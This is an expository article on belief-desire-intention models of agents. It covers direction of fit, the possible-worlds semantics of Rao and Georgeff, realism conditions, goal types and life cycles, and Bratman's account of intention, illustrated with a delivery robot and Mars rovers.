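# Beliefs, Goals, Intentions and Evaluative Attitudes in Belief-Desire-Intention Models of Agents

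## Two meanings of "attitude"

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) model describes an agent by what it takes to be true, what it wants, and what it has committed to doing. The agent can be a person, but most of the models come from computer science. Engineers there build programs and robots around these components, and logicians work out how the components should constrain one another. People in this field call beliefs, desires and intentions "attitudes". Psychologists use the same word for a different kind of state, a lasting tendency to favour or disfavour something.

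A delivery robot in an office building has to get a parcel to an office on the fourth floor by noon. It believes the lift works and intends to take it. It also has a standing tendency to avoid disturbing people. On every errand, it waits when two people are talking in a doorway and goes the long way round a meeting room.

The robot's goal, belief and intention each have as their object a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. The goal is that the parcel reaches the office by noon, the belief is that the lift works, and the intention is that the robot takes the lift. The entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P a sentence expressing the proposition. A can vary while P stays the same. For example, one robot may believe that the lift works, another may doubt it, and a third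 may want it to work. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, and BDI researchers often call them mental attitudes.

The robot's tendency to avoid disturbing people does not fit the form because its object is a kind of thing, disturbing people, which the robot is against. "Evaluative attitude" is the clearer name for such a state.

The robot's tendency to avoid disturbing people differs from a desire whose content is the proposition that it disturbs nobody. A robot with that desire fails as soon as it squeezes past one person in a corridor, and the desire does not distinguish this from rolling into a job interview. The robot in the example tends to avoid both, the interview much more strongly, but it will still squeeze past somebody if noon is close enough. A desire to disturb people as little as the errand allows comes closer to this tendency, but only because it adds a comparison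 between degrees of disturbance and the demands of the errand, which the simple desire lacked.

BDI researchers took their usage from philosophy. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions play a distinct role in practical reasoning and do not reduce to beliefs and desires. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalized part of his theory in logic in 1990, defining intentions in terms of beliefs and goals over time. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) then gave intentions the same standing as beliefs and goals. In the 1980s, Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky had developed the Procedural Reasoning System, a program that chooses among stored procedures based on its current beliefs and goals.

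These researchers wanted systems that could act sensibly in a changing environment with little time to compute. The example in Rao and Georgeff's *BDI Agents* (1995) is OASIS, an air-traffic management system then under test at Sydney airport. Such a system estimates when aircraft will arrive, puts them in order and instructs the pilots. It gets wind readings from only some aircraft at some places, so it needs a component that stores and updates information about the whole environment. Rao and Georgeff call this component the system's beliefs. The system may have to land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and maximise runway throughput, which may not all be possible together. Information about these objectives makes up its desires. The system does not have time to recompute everything whenever the wind shifts, but it also cannot safely follow an old plan to the end regardless of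 changes. It therefore needs intentions, which are a record of the course of action it has currently chosen. None of this requires an inner life, since a belief in this sense can be a variable or a database entry.

Rao and Georgeff report that decision theorists and planning researchers doubted that an agent needs all three of beliefs, desires and intentions, while sociologists and researchers in distributed AI doubted that three were enough. They answered that all three are necessary in domains like air traffic, but expressly did not claim that the three are adequate. The robot's reluctance to disturb people could reasonably be considered something missing from the list.

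### Direction of fit

Beliefs differ from desires and intentions in what should change when they don't match the world. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, illustrated the difference with a man who goes shopping with a list and a detective who follows him, writing down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. If the man's list has tea on it and he buys coffee, the mistake is in what he did, and he cannot correct it by crossing out "tea". If the detective writes "tea" when the man buys coffee, the mistake is in the record, and the detective corrects it by altering his list, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas a desire is a demand that the world fit it.

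The delivery robot illustrates both directions. If it finds the lift doors taped shut, it should give up its belief that the lift works. If it notices at half past eleven that the parcel is still in the lobby, it should keep its goal of having the parcel upstairs by noon and act to achieve it.

"Fit" is a metaphor that needs explaining. Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) defended the view that motivation always needs a desire, and his 1994 book *The Moral Problem* explained direction of fit through dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. A glass sitting safely in a cupboard is still fragile, for example, because it would tend to break if struck. On Smith's account, roughly, a belief that *p* tends to disappear when the subject has a perception with the content that not *p*. A desire that *p* tends to survive the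 same perception and disposes the subject to bring *p* about.

Smith's odd phrase "a perception with the content that not *p*" keeps his account of belief from being circular. A fact changes someone's beliefs only if she registers it, so Smith needs a state that brings the fact to her mind. If that state were a belief that not *p*, he would be explaining belief in terms of belief. The same problem would arise if it were a perception *that* not *p*, because we don't say that someone perceives that the road is wet unless she believes it is. But she can have a perception with the content that not *p* without believing that not *p*, since she may think the perception is an illusion.

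But if the perception is not itself a belief, it may have no effect on belief at all. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, give the example of the puddles that seem to lie on a hot, dry road. An experienced driver sees them but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Smith could instead require that the driver take the perception as evidence of water, but taking something as evidence is already a belief, so the account would be circular again.

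Sobel and Copp give counterexamples for both belief and desire. Fred is sure it will not rain. He looks at black clouds, agrees that it looks like rain, and remains sure. His belief doesn't tend to go away, but it would be strange to reclassify it as a wish. Sue roots for the 49ers, an American football team, until they start losing, and then she roots for someone else. Her desire goes away when the world fails to match it, but it was still a desire. Smith had suggested that in awkward cases a desire might show itself in a willingness to buy lottery tickets with the desired outcome as the prize. Sobel and Copp answer that Sue wanted the 49ers to beat their opponents in a contest, which a lottery cannot award as a prize.

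A further attempt to distinguish beliefs from desires counts a state with the content that *p* as a belief if any kind of state with the content that not *p* tends to remove it, and as a desire otherwise. This test wrongly classes intentions as beliefs. Someone who *intends* to visit Paris and then acquires a desire not to go has some tendency to drop the intention, whereas a desire to visit can persist alongside a desire not to. The test misclassifies desires too, since a person who becomes thoroughly content with never having seen Paris tends to stop wanting to see it.

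Other philosophers read direction of fit as a matter of what ought to happen: a belief ought to change when it doesn't match the world. Sobel and Copp think Anscombe understood it this way, and *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) defends a normative account after raising difficulties for Smith's analysis and for a rival one by Lloyd Humberstone. The normative reading handles the case of Fred well, since perhaps he ought to change his mind even though he won't. It works less well as a definition. If a belief is defined as a state one ought to have only when its content is true, we must already know which states can be true and which can only be satisfied, and this is the distinction the definition was meant to explain. If the norm instead relates the belief to a perception, the problem of the dismissed puddle returns.

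These objections seem strong against any attempt to define belief in terms that don't already presuppose it. They are much weaker against the ordinary use of the distinction. Sobel and Copp themselves accept that beliefs and desires are subject to different standards, and that is enough for an engineer deciding whether a register in the robot's memory should change when the lift breaks down.

Aaron Sloman, Ron Chrisley and Matthias Scheutz offered a definition better suited to engineers in *The Architectural Basis of Affective States and Processes* (2005). They define a *desire-like* state of a system as one whose function is to get the system to preserve or change something in the world, which may include part of the system itself. A *belief-like* state is one whose function is to provide information that can help desire-like states serve that function. The robot's record that the lift works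 is belief-like only because the route planner uses it to get the parcel upstairs.

Describing states by their functions also handles the awkward cases better than describing them by their tendencies. A smoke alarm with a flat battery still has the function of detecting smoke. Similarly, a belief that resists revision can still have the function of informing action, and a desire that changes easily can still have the function of getting Sue to cheer. This approach does require saying what determines a state's function. The design largely settles this for a robot with a hand-written planner, but the question is much harder for a human being.

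Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz classify attitudes, goals, intentions and moods as desire-like states, which is correct given their definition. The robot's goal of delivering by noon and its intention to take the lift both lead it to change the world, and its tendency to avoid disturbing people leads it to preserve the peace in the corridor. Direction of fit therefore distinguishes the robot's belief about the lift from these three states, but does not distinguish the three from one another.

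Philosophers often accept this lumping. The topic summary in PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes that "desire" is frequently a technical term for any motivational state, and lecture notes on Smith from MIT OpenCourseWare use the wider term "pro-attitude" because hopes and wishes have the same direction of fit as desires. A broad category suits the question of whether belief alone can move anyone to act, but it is poorly suited to finding out what a particular agent is trying to do. An observer who sees the robot take the long corridor, and concludes only that something desire-like moved it, has learned almost nothing about what it will do tomorrow.

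Goals and evaluative attitudes support different predictions about an agent's later behaviour. A robot's goal of delivering a parcel by noon ends at noon at the latest, in success or failure. A tendency to avoid disturbing people has no such end point and doesn't specify an outcome for the robot to bring about. A robot with this tendency and no errand can stand still, whereas one with a parcel due at noon has something to do.

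In *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, Sloman (2004) made a similar complaint about the word "emotion". He argued that a general preference for saving effort differs in many ways from the fear caused by a stampeding herd, including how long it lasts. A theory that groups them together needs a very broad category (he suggests "affect"), which it must then divide into desires, preferences, attitudes, values, moods and so on to preserve the differences.

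If the robot stores the sentence "disturbing people is bad" as information, it has a belief about value, with the same direction of fit as any other belief. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether such a belief can move an agent without help from a desire. A robot can clearly have the belief without being moved by it, since the sentence can be stored in a database that the route planner never reads, and the robot can go on interrupting meetings.

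### Standing and occurrent states

A state is *occurrent* while it is active in what the agent is thinking or doing, and *standing* if the agent has it, whether or not it is active. As the robot crosses the lobby, its belief that the lift works is merely standing. The belief becomes occurrent when the planner reads it to choose a route, and is merely standing again afterwards. Similarly, most of a person's beliefs about the geography of their home town are merely standing at any given moment.

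Standing states are easiest to understand as dispositions. Tumulty (2012) assumes that a belief is a set of dispositions to think, feel and behave in certain ways, and adds that a person can have a disposition without showing it. Someone planning your surprise party is still disposed to say what she believes when asked, but she has an excuse for keeping quiet about the party in front of you. Sloman makes the same point about feelings. Grief can last for years and surface only when there is a reminder or when other things stop competing for attention, and a desire for revenge can lie dormant for long stretches.

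The distinction between episodes and dispositions does not separate mental attitudes from evaluative ones. The robot's belief about the lift is a standing state for most of the morning, and its reluctance to disturb people has active moments, as when it slows down outside a doorway. However, an evaluative attitude has to be lasting to count as one, while a belief may last only a second. For example, the robot may believe that the lift is on the second floor only until the lift reaches the third.

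Standing states are also hard to identify from observed behaviour. In an empty building, a robot that avoids disturbing people and a robot that is indifferent to them take the same corridors at the same speed. They still differ in what they would do if somebody stepped out of an office.

### Belief as truth in every compatible world

Logicians need a way to write "the agent believes *p*" that doesn't depend on how any particular agent stores its beliefs. They usually use a set of possible worlds, where a world is a complete way things might be. The set contains every world compatible with what the agent believes, and the agent believes *p* if *p* is true in all of them.

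Suppose the robot is sure that the lift works but has no idea whether the fourth-floor corridor is empty or whether the office door is open. Two open questions with two answers each give four combinations. If nothing else is in doubt, that makes four worlds, and the lift works in every one. So the robot believes that the lift works. The corridor is empty in two of the worlds and occupied in the other two, so the robot believes neither that it is empty nor that it isn't. In symbols, with $B_t$ for the set of compatible worlds at time $t$:

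$$\mathrm{BEL}(p)\ \text{holds at } t \iff p \text{ is true at } t \text{ in every world in } B_t$$

An agent usually learns something by ruling out worlds. When a camera shows people in the corridor, the robot rules out the two worlds in which the corridor is empty. The corridor is occupied in both remaining worlds, so the robot now believes that it is occupied. If the robot discovers that the lift has broken down, however, it needs a new set of worlds, because the lift works in all of its current ones and ruling them out would leave none. Rao and Georgeff allow for this by letting the set vary with time, so the worlds compatible with an agent's beliefs at 11:40 need not be among those compatible at 11:30.

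Given the set of worlds, this definition determines which sentences of the form "the agent believes *p*" are true. It does not explain what makes a state a belief, and "compatible with what the agent believes" would be circular as an explanation. It is therefore not an alternative to Smith's definition or to that of Sloman and his colleagues. Rao and Georgeff treat goals and intentions in the same way, each with its own set of worlds.

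No such set represents the robot's reluctance to disturb people. The set of worlds in which it disturbs nobody represents an all-or-nothing desire, which does not describe this robot. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff begin with a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events with a probability for each chance and a payoff for each outcome, and convert it into sets of worlds. They then reduce the probabilities and payoffs to yes or no, so that an agent either desires a proposition or does not. They have good reason to do this, since designers often lack reliable numbers. But the payoffs might have represented the robot's evaluative attitude better, with a small deduction for squeezing past one person and a large one for interrupting an interview. After the reduction, the logic can still record that the robot has the goal of using the quiet corridor this morning, but not how much the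 robot valued the quiet or what it would have given up to keep it.

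## Beliefs and goals

At 11:30 the delivery robot needs beliefs about how things are and what it could do next, and its goal concerns what will have happened by noon. Sets of worlds can represent these beliefs and this goal only if each world includes a future. Rao and Georgeff therefore treat each world as a time tree with a single past and a branching future.

### Time trees

Each branch leaving a point in the tree represents an action the agent can take there. If the robot can set off for the lift or for the stairs, the present point has a branch for each. The agent may try an action and fail, so a label on each step records whether the attempt succeeded. In Rao and Georgeff's example, a thief who robs a bank, one who tries and fails, and one who never tries all leave the world in different states.

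The branches represent the robot's choices, not its ignorance. The robot can't choose whether the lift works, so if it doesn't know, it needs one tree in which the lift works and another in which it doesn't.

A path is one complete route through a tree's future. It satisfies "eventually $p$", written $\Diamond p$, if $p$ is true at some point along it, and "always $p$", written $\Box p$, if $p$ is true at every point. Two operators turn claims about paths into claims about the present moment:

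$$\text{optional}(\psi) \iff \psi \text{ is true of at least one path from here}$$

$$\text{inevitable}(\psi) \iff \psi \text{ is true of every path from here}$$

For the robot, it may be optional that the parcel eventually reaches the office and inevitable that noon eventually comes.

At time $t$ in world $w$, the agent has a set of worlds compatible with its beliefs ($B^w_t$), another for its goals ($G^w_t$) and another for its intentions ($I^w_t$). As before, the agent believes $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true at $t$ in every world in $B^w_t$. Goals and intentions have matching truth conditions:

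$$\mathrm{GOAL}(\varphi) \iff \varphi \text{ is true at } t \text{ in every world in } G^w_t$$

$$\mathrm{INTEND}(\varphi) \iff \varphi \text{ is true at } t \text{ in every world in } I^w_t$$

The sets depend on $w$ because the robot could have had different beliefs, for instance if somebody had told it about the lift. This dependence also lets the logic express beliefs about beliefs, since each belief world has its own set of belief worlds.

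All three truth conditions have the same form, so they cannot explain how believing something differs from having it as a goal. The differences have to come from how the three sets relate to each other and when they change.

### From desires to goals

For Rao and Georgeff, goals are chosen desires that are consistent with one another and that the agent believes it can achieve. The robot can want both to deliver the parcel by noon and to spend the whole morning on its charger, but it can't have both as goals.

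They express believed achievability with the idea of a sub-world, which is what remains of a time tree after someone cuts off some of its branches and leaves everything on the others unchanged. Every belief world must have a goal world among its sub-worlds. In other words, however things turn out to be, the robot must believe that it has some way of acting that achieves its goals. Rao and Georgeff call this requirement strong realism, and its formal statement is their condition CI1:

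$$\text{for every } w' \in B^w_t \text{ there is a } w'' \in G^w_t \text{ that is a sub-world of } w'$$

A parallel condition, CI2, requires every goal world to have an intention world among its sub-worlds.

The agent must believe that it can achieve all its goals together, not just each one separately. Suppose the robot has three parcels for three distant offices and has time to deliver any two of them by noon, but not all three. It can want to deliver all three, but it has to choose which deliveries to adopt as goals. GOAL covers only what is true in every goal world, so if all three deliveries were goals, every goal world would have to contain all of them. Each goal world must also be a sub-world of a belief world, and no belief world has a branch on which all three parcels arrive by noon.

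The logic doesn't represent this choice. It has no operator for desires, so no formula can express that the robot wanted to stay on its charger and gave up that desire. In *Deliberation and Its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, another 1991 paper, Rao and Georgeff used a decision tree to model the choice and possible worlds for the resulting intentions.

### A model with two belief worlds

Suppose that at 11:30 the robot, which can climb stairs slowly, doesn't know whether the lift works. It can try the lift, take the stairs or stay in the lobby. If it tries the lift and finds it broken, it will be too late to climb. The robot therefore has two belief worlds with three branches each:

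| Belief world | Try the lift | Take the stairs | Stay in the lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b_1$: the lift works | parcel arrives by noon | parcel arrives by noon | parcel is late |
| $b_2$: the lift is broken | parcel is late | parcel arrives by noon | parcel is late |

To get the goal worlds, we cut every branch on which the parcel is late. That leaves $g_1$ with the lift and the stairs and $g_2$ with only the stairs. The robot then commits to the stairs, the only route that works in both worlds. Cutting the lift branch from $g_1$ gives the intention world $i_1$. Nothing needs cutting from $g_2$, so $i_2$ is the same tree as $g_2$, which the definition allows because every tree counts as a sub-world of itself. Each belief world has its goal world and each goal world has its intention world, so CI1 and CI2 both hold.

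Let $p$ be the proposition that the parcel is in the office at noon or earlier. The truth conditions give these results:

- The robot does not believe that the lift works, since this is false in $b_2$. It does not believe that the lift is broken either, since this is false in $b_1$.
- $\mathrm{BEL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond p)$ is true because both belief worlds have a stairs branch. $\mathrm{BEL}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond p)$ is false because the robot could stay in the lobby.
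- $\mathrm{GOAL}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond p)$ is true because the parcel arrives by noon on every branch of $g_1$ and $g_2$.
- The robot intends to take the stairs, because every branch of $i_1$ and $i_2$ begins with them. Taking the stairs is not one of its goals, because $g_1$ still has a lift branch.

The last result is consistent with Rao and Georgeff's formal axioms, which are weaker than their remark that an agent can intend a course of action only if it is one of the agent's goals. Under axiom AI1, $\mathrm{GOAL}(\alpha)$ implies $\mathrm{BEL}(\alpha)$, and under AI2, $\mathrm{INTEND}(\alpha)$ implies $\mathrm{GOAL}(\alpha)$. Both axioms apply only to what they call O-formulas, roughly, formulas that claim some path exists and make no claim about all paths. In their notation, "the robot takes the stairs" means that taking the stairs comes next on *every* path, so it isn't an O-formula.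 The intention to take the stairs therefore implies only that the robot has the goal of having the stairs as an option, and believes that it has this option.

This restriction holds because a goal world may leave out some paths of the belief world we cut it from. If the parcel arrives on some path of the goal world, the belief world has the same path. But if the parcel arrives on every path of the goal world, the belief world may still have other paths on which it doesn't.

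Plain facts about the present also count as O-formulas. Cutting off future branches doesn't change where the parcel is at 11:30, so if the robot believes the parcel is in the lobby, its goal can't be that the parcel is in the office, only that it *will* be.

The model satisfies the sub-world conditions but not all of Rao and Georgeff's axioms. Two other axioms are that an agent who intends to do a simple action next does it, and that an agent who has an intention believes that it has it. The agent also believes all the axioms. So once the robot intends to take the stairs, it believes that it has this intention and that, if it has it, it takes the stairs. It must therefore believe that it takes the stairs. This means taking them on every path, so its belief worlds can no longer have the lift branches that were supposed to represent its other option. A logic that marked one path as the actual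 future could avoid this, because the robot could then believe that it will take the stairs and that it could have taken the lift.

### Realism, strong realism and weak realism

Cohen and Levesque relate goals to beliefs differently. Each of their worlds has a single future, so the robot's choices appear as separate worlds, and the six cells in the table above become six belief worlds. They require every goal world to be a belief world, a condition they call realism. The robot's goal worlds might then be the three in which the parcel arrives by noon.

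Suppose the building manager will test the fire alarm at one o'clock, and the robot believes that nothing can prevent this. The alarm sounds in all six belief worlds and therefore in all three goal worlds, so the robot has the goal that the alarm sounds. More generally, under realism, everything an agent believes is also one of its goals.

This is less strange if "goal" just means whatever is true in every future that the agent has selected. The alarm goes off in every future the agent considers possible, so it goes off in every future the agent can select. But a goal in this sense needn't be something the agent is trying to bring about. Cohen and Levesque's achievement goals also require the agent to believe that the outcome isn't true yet, but the alarm meets that requirement too until one o'clock.

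Strong realism doesn't solve this problem by itself. In the model above, the alarm sounds on every branch of $b_1$ and $b_2$. Cutting branches from these worlds to form $g_1$ and $g_2$ leaves the alarm sounding on every branch that remains, so it is still a goal. Rao and Georgeff avoid this by allowing extra goal worlds that are not sub-worlds of any belief world. We can add $g_3$, in which the parcel arrives by noon and the alarm never sounds, and give it an intention world that begins with the stairs. CI1 permits this because it requires a goal world for every belief world but not a belief world for every goal world. The alarm no longer sounds in every goal world, so it is no longer a goal. Rao and Georgeff use the same method to stop the logic from implying that an agent intends every side effect it foresees.

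It isn't clear what $g_3$ represents. Rao and Georgeff explain the other goal worlds by saying, for example, that if the actual world is $b_1$, the robot's goals are those given by $g_1$. This doesn't work for $g_3$, because the robot is certain that the actual world isn't like that. Perhaps $g_3$ is a future the robot would have liked, but then the goal worlds include both futures it is pursuing and futures it has given up on. The logic also doesn't require $g_3$. It allows the robot not to have the alarm as a goal, but whether the alarm is a goal depends on which worlds the modeller included.

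Strong realism is also too demanding for some agents. A rescue team searching a collapsed building may not know whether anyone inside is alive. In some of the team's belief worlds everyone is dead. Those worlds have no sub-world in which someone is rescued, so rescuing someone can't be the team's goal. Rao and Georgeff could reply that its goal is to rescue anyone who is alive, which it can achieve even if nobody is alive. This seems a reasonable description, although the team would probably say that it was trying to rescue someone.

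*Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, also by Rao and Georgeff, combines the ideas behind realism and strong realism. The asymmetry thesis is Bratman's claim that it is irrational to intend something while believing you won't do it, but can be rational to intend it without believing you will. Rao and Georgeff judge that Cohen and Levesque's logic captures some aspects of the thesis but leaves some side-effect problems unsolved. They say their own earlier logic solves all the side-effect problems but captures only a weak form of the thesis.

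The compromise now known as weak realism requires that at least one goal world also be a belief world, at least where worlds are lines. If the agent has $\varphi$ as a goal, it must not believe that $\varphi$ is false:

$$\mathrm{GOAL}(\varphi) \supset \neg\mathrm{BEL}(\neg\varphi)$$

The rescue team can now have the goal of rescuing someone, since it believes this might happen. The robot can have a goal world without the alarm, as long as it believes another of its goal worlds is possible.

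| Condition | Requirement | Must the robot have the alarm as a goal? | Can the rescue team have the goal of rescuing someone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | every goal world is a belief world | yes | yes |
| Strong realism | every belief world has a goal world among its sub-worlds | no, given an extra goal world | no |
| Weak realism | at least one goal world is a belief world | no, given an extra goal world | yes |

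All three conditions rule out goals the agent believes are impossible. Strong realism suits a system that should pursue only what it can achieve in every situation it considers possible. Weak realism seems better for a person, or for a robot that has to search for things.

### Axioms and logical omniscience

Belief obeys a set of axioms known as KD45:

- **K:** If the agent believes $\varphi$ and believes that $\varphi$ implies $\psi$, it believes $\psi$.
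- **D:** The agent does not believe both $\varphi$ and its negation.
- **4:** If the agent believes $\varphi$, it believes that it believes $\varphi$.
- **5:** If the agent does not believe $\varphi$, it believes that it does not believe $\varphi$.

None of these axioms requires beliefs to be true, so the robot can be wrong about the lift. The model above satisfies axioms 4 and 5 because the robot has the same two belief worlds in $b_1$ and $b_2$ as in the actual world.

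Goals and intentions obey only K and D, so an agent with the goal of delivering a parcel doesn't need a further goal of having that goal. Rao and Georgeff do require the agent to believe that it has each of its goals. This is reasonable for a robot whose goals are in a list it can read, but people are sometimes wrong about what they are trying to do.

Every logical truth is also a belief, a goal and an intention of the agent. For example, the robot has the goal that the lift either works or doesn't. This follows from the truth conditions, because a logical truth is true in every world, including every goal world. By axiom K, the agent also believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience.

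This problem is especially awkward for this theory, since researchers gave agents intentions partly because agents in changing environments don't have time to work everything out. Suppose the robot has forty parcels with different deadlines and knows all the distances and its own speed. Whether some order of delivery meets every deadline follows from those facts, so the robot in the logic already believes the answer, while a real robot might search for hours to find it.

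Goals have a similar problem. If the robot has the goal that the parcel reaches the office by noon, it also has the goal that the parcel either reaches the office by noon or falls down the stairs. Dropping the parcel down the stairs would make the second statement true, but nobody would say that the robot had achieved one of its goals. The definition correctly identifies what is true in every goal world, but it does not distinguish what the agent aims at from what merely follows from that aim.

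Rao and Georgeff note that Brian Chellas's minimal models, a different semantics, would partly solve the problem. A minimal model lists the propositions the agent believes instead of using one set of worlds, and the list need not include everything that follows from them. The solution is partial because each proposition is still a set of worlds, so an agent who believes one sentence also believes every logically equivalent sentence. Rao and Georgeff kept the more traditional semantics.

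According to Rao and Georgeff (1995), critics also complained that such logics lacked complete axiomatizations and that nobody could compute with them efficiently. People who build agents therefore usually store goals as explicit items in a program, along with rules for handling them.

### Kinds of goal in agent programs

Agent programmers use "goal" in several senses. Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, proposed a definition to cover them all, in which a goal represents developments of the system that the agent prefers and has chosen to put effort into bringing about. The system may include the environment and other agents. The effort requirement distinguishes a goal from a specification that an engineer uses to check a program, because a specification can describe the desired behaviour without the program using it to make decisions.

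Van Riemsdijk and her colleagues distinguish declarative goals, which concern states of the world, from procedural goals, which are goals to carry out actions. Declarative goals include achievement, maintenance and query goals. An achievement goal is to reach a state at some point, such as having the parcel in the office, and a maintenance goal is to keep a state true, such as having enough charge. In Rao and Georgeff's notation these would be $\mathrm{GOAL}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond\varphi)$ and $\mathrm{GOAL}(\text{inevitable}\,\Box\varphi)$. A query goal is to find out whether something is true.

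The difference between declarative and procedural goals matters when an agent completes a plan without achieving the plan's purpose. *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2013) describes an incident with Sojourner, the rover that NASA landed on Mars in 1997. Its instructions for one day were to back up to a rock called Soufflé, place its spectrometer arm on the rock, take extensive measurements and then drive to another rock. The rover positioned itself wrongly, so it collected no useful data and could not visit the rock again. A rover with the declarative goal of having data about Soufflé would have had a reason to try again before driving off, if it could have detected that the data were useless.

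Many BDI programming languages work with event-goals, which are closer to procedural goals. Sardina and Padgham's *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* describes how an event, such as a delivery request, leads the program to search its library for a plan that handles that kind of request and suits its current beliefs. If the plan fails, the program tries another suitable one, and once a plan runs to the end, the program treats the event as handled. If the robot's plan is to go to the office, open its tray for thirty seconds and close it, the robot can complete the plan even if nobody takes the parcel.

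Their language CANPLAN2 therefore also has a construct $\mathrm{Goal}(\varphi_s, P, \varphi_f)$, with which the agent tries to achieve $\varphi_s$ by running the program $P$ and gives up if $\varphi_f$ becomes true. If $P$ finishes and $\varphi_s$ is still false, the agent runs $P$ again. If $\varphi_s$ becomes true while $P$ is running, perhaps because somebody else has delivered the parcel, the agent stops. Sardina and Padgham want declarative goals to be persistent, possible and not yet achieved. Rao and Georgeff's logic does not have the last requirement. In their logic, the robot can still have the goal $\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond p$ when the parcel is already in the office, because "eventually" includes now.

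Maintenance goals are harder to program. Keeping something true may require the agent to refrain from actions as well as to take them, in which case it has to predict what its actions will do. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues therefore implement a simpler version, the reactive maintenance goal, in which the agent waits for the condition to fail and then restores it. They express it as $\Box(\neg\varphi \rightarrow \Diamond\varphi)$, which means that whenever $\varphi$ is false, it eventually becomes true again. This requirement is very weak because it sets no time limit. A robot that left its battery flat for a year before each recharge would satisfy it. Their program responds sooner than the formula requires, because a failure activates the goal and the agent then starts generating plans to restore $\varphi$.

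### The life cycle of a goal

In the framework of Harland and colleagues, an agent can stop working on a goal without giving it up. A new goal begins as *pending*: the agent has adopted it for consideration but is not yet working on it. When the agent activates an achievement goal, the goal becomes *active* and the agent finds a plan for it. When the agent activates a maintenance goal, the goal enters a *monitoring* state and becomes active only if the condition it is meant to maintain fails or the agent predicts that it will. The agent can *suspend* a goal in any of these states and resume it later. It can also *drop* the goal, ending it immediately, or *abort* it, cleaning up first. For example, a rover that aborts an experiment might notify mission control before discarding the goal.

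In one worked example, the rover Curiosity has an experiment to do and a maintenance goal of keeping its battery at 10 per cent or more. During the experiment, it predicts that the charge will fall too low. The maintenance goal becomes active and produces an achievement goal to recharge, and the rover suspends the experiment. Once it has recharged, the maintenance goal returns to monitoring and the experiment resumes. Later the rover detects an interesting rock and suspends the experiment again to investigate the rock. As night approaches, it suspends both scientific goals until dawn, but not the maintenance goal, because it depends on the battery's charge.

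Rao and Georgeff's truth conditions can't easily represent the suspended experiment. While the rover recharges, it isn't pursuing the experiment, but it hasn't abandoned it either. If the completed experiment stayed in every goal world throughout, GOAL wouldn't distinguish the suspended goal from an active one. Removing it from those worlds would make the rover appear to have dropped the goal. An observer who saw the rover leave a half-finished experiment could make the same mistake.

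Harland and his colleagues wrote a prototype of about 750 lines in Prolog, a logic programming language, and used it to check the example. In a simplified scenario, the rules produced the intended sequence of states. They deliberately leave out the question of when an agent *should* suspend or drop a goal. When the agent decides to suspend goal $g$, the program adds the formula $\text{suspend}(g)$ to the agent's beliefs, and the rules then carry out the suspension. Although this entry is stored as a belief, it isn't really belief-like under the functional definition that Sloman and his colleagues gave, because its job is to change what happens to the goal.

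The rover's battery goal also makes it harder to distinguish goals from evaluative attitudes, because it has features one might expect of an evaluative attitude. Unlike a delivery goal, it has no success condition, so it lasts as long as the rover does, unless the hardware fails. It can go for hours without causing any action, and it produces new goals when needed.

Suppose the delivery robot has the maintenance goal of staying at least two metres from people who are talking. It will wait at doorways and go the long way round a meeting room, much like a robot with a tendency to avoid disturbing people. But its goal is all-or-nothing, like the simple desire to disturb nobody, so it treats a chat by the coffee machine the same as a job interview. A designer could add a second goal with a larger distance for interviews and give that goal priority. With enough additional goals, she could make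 the robot's behaviour as finely graded as she liked.

The two-metre rule also doesn't cover someone asleep in an armchair. A robot that was against disturbing people would presumably go around the sleeper too, but the other robot would need yet another goal. It is unclear whether a long enough list of such goals would amount to an evaluative attitude or only imitate one in the cases the designer had thought of.

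## Intentions

The delivery robot's goal is to have the parcel in the office by noon. If the robot knows that the lift works, it can achieve this goal by taking either the lift or the stairs. The goal alone doesn't determine which one it takes, but an intention to take one of them does. Philosophers and logicians disagree about whether an intention is a state distinct from beliefs and desires or only a particular pattern of them.

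### Bratman's argument

Rao and Georgeff note that most philosophical theories reduce intentions to beliefs and desires. On a simple version of this view, someone intends to go to Paris if she wants to go more than she wants any alternative and believes that she will go. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman argues against such reductions based on the roles that intentions have in practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) summarise his argument in *BDI Logics*, using a trip to Paris as an example.

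Bratman's first premise is that an intention settles what to do. Intentions and desires are both pro-attitudes, but a desire is only a potential influence on action, whereas an intention controls it. For example, someone may want both to visit Paris next spring and to save the money. She can have both desires all winter without acting on either. Once she intends to go, she will go unless something interferes. A stronger desire wouldn't have the same effect, since she could want the trip more than anything else and still be undecided.

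Intentions also resist reconsideration, which Bratman calls their inertia. People rarely have time to work out the best action at the moment of acting, so they decide some things in advance and leave them decided. They also need to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions. A traveller who reconsidered every morning whether to go to Paris could not usefully book a hotel or tell a friend when to expect her. Desires don't need this stability. She makes no mistake if she wants to go one day and has lost interest the next.

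Someone who intends to do something, unlike someone who merely wants to, also has to work out how to do it. When the traveller first forms the intention to go to Paris, she has only a partial plan, with no date, transport or place to stay. Over the following months she picks a weekend, decides to take the train instead of the plane, and later chooses the seven o'clock train over the nine o'clock.

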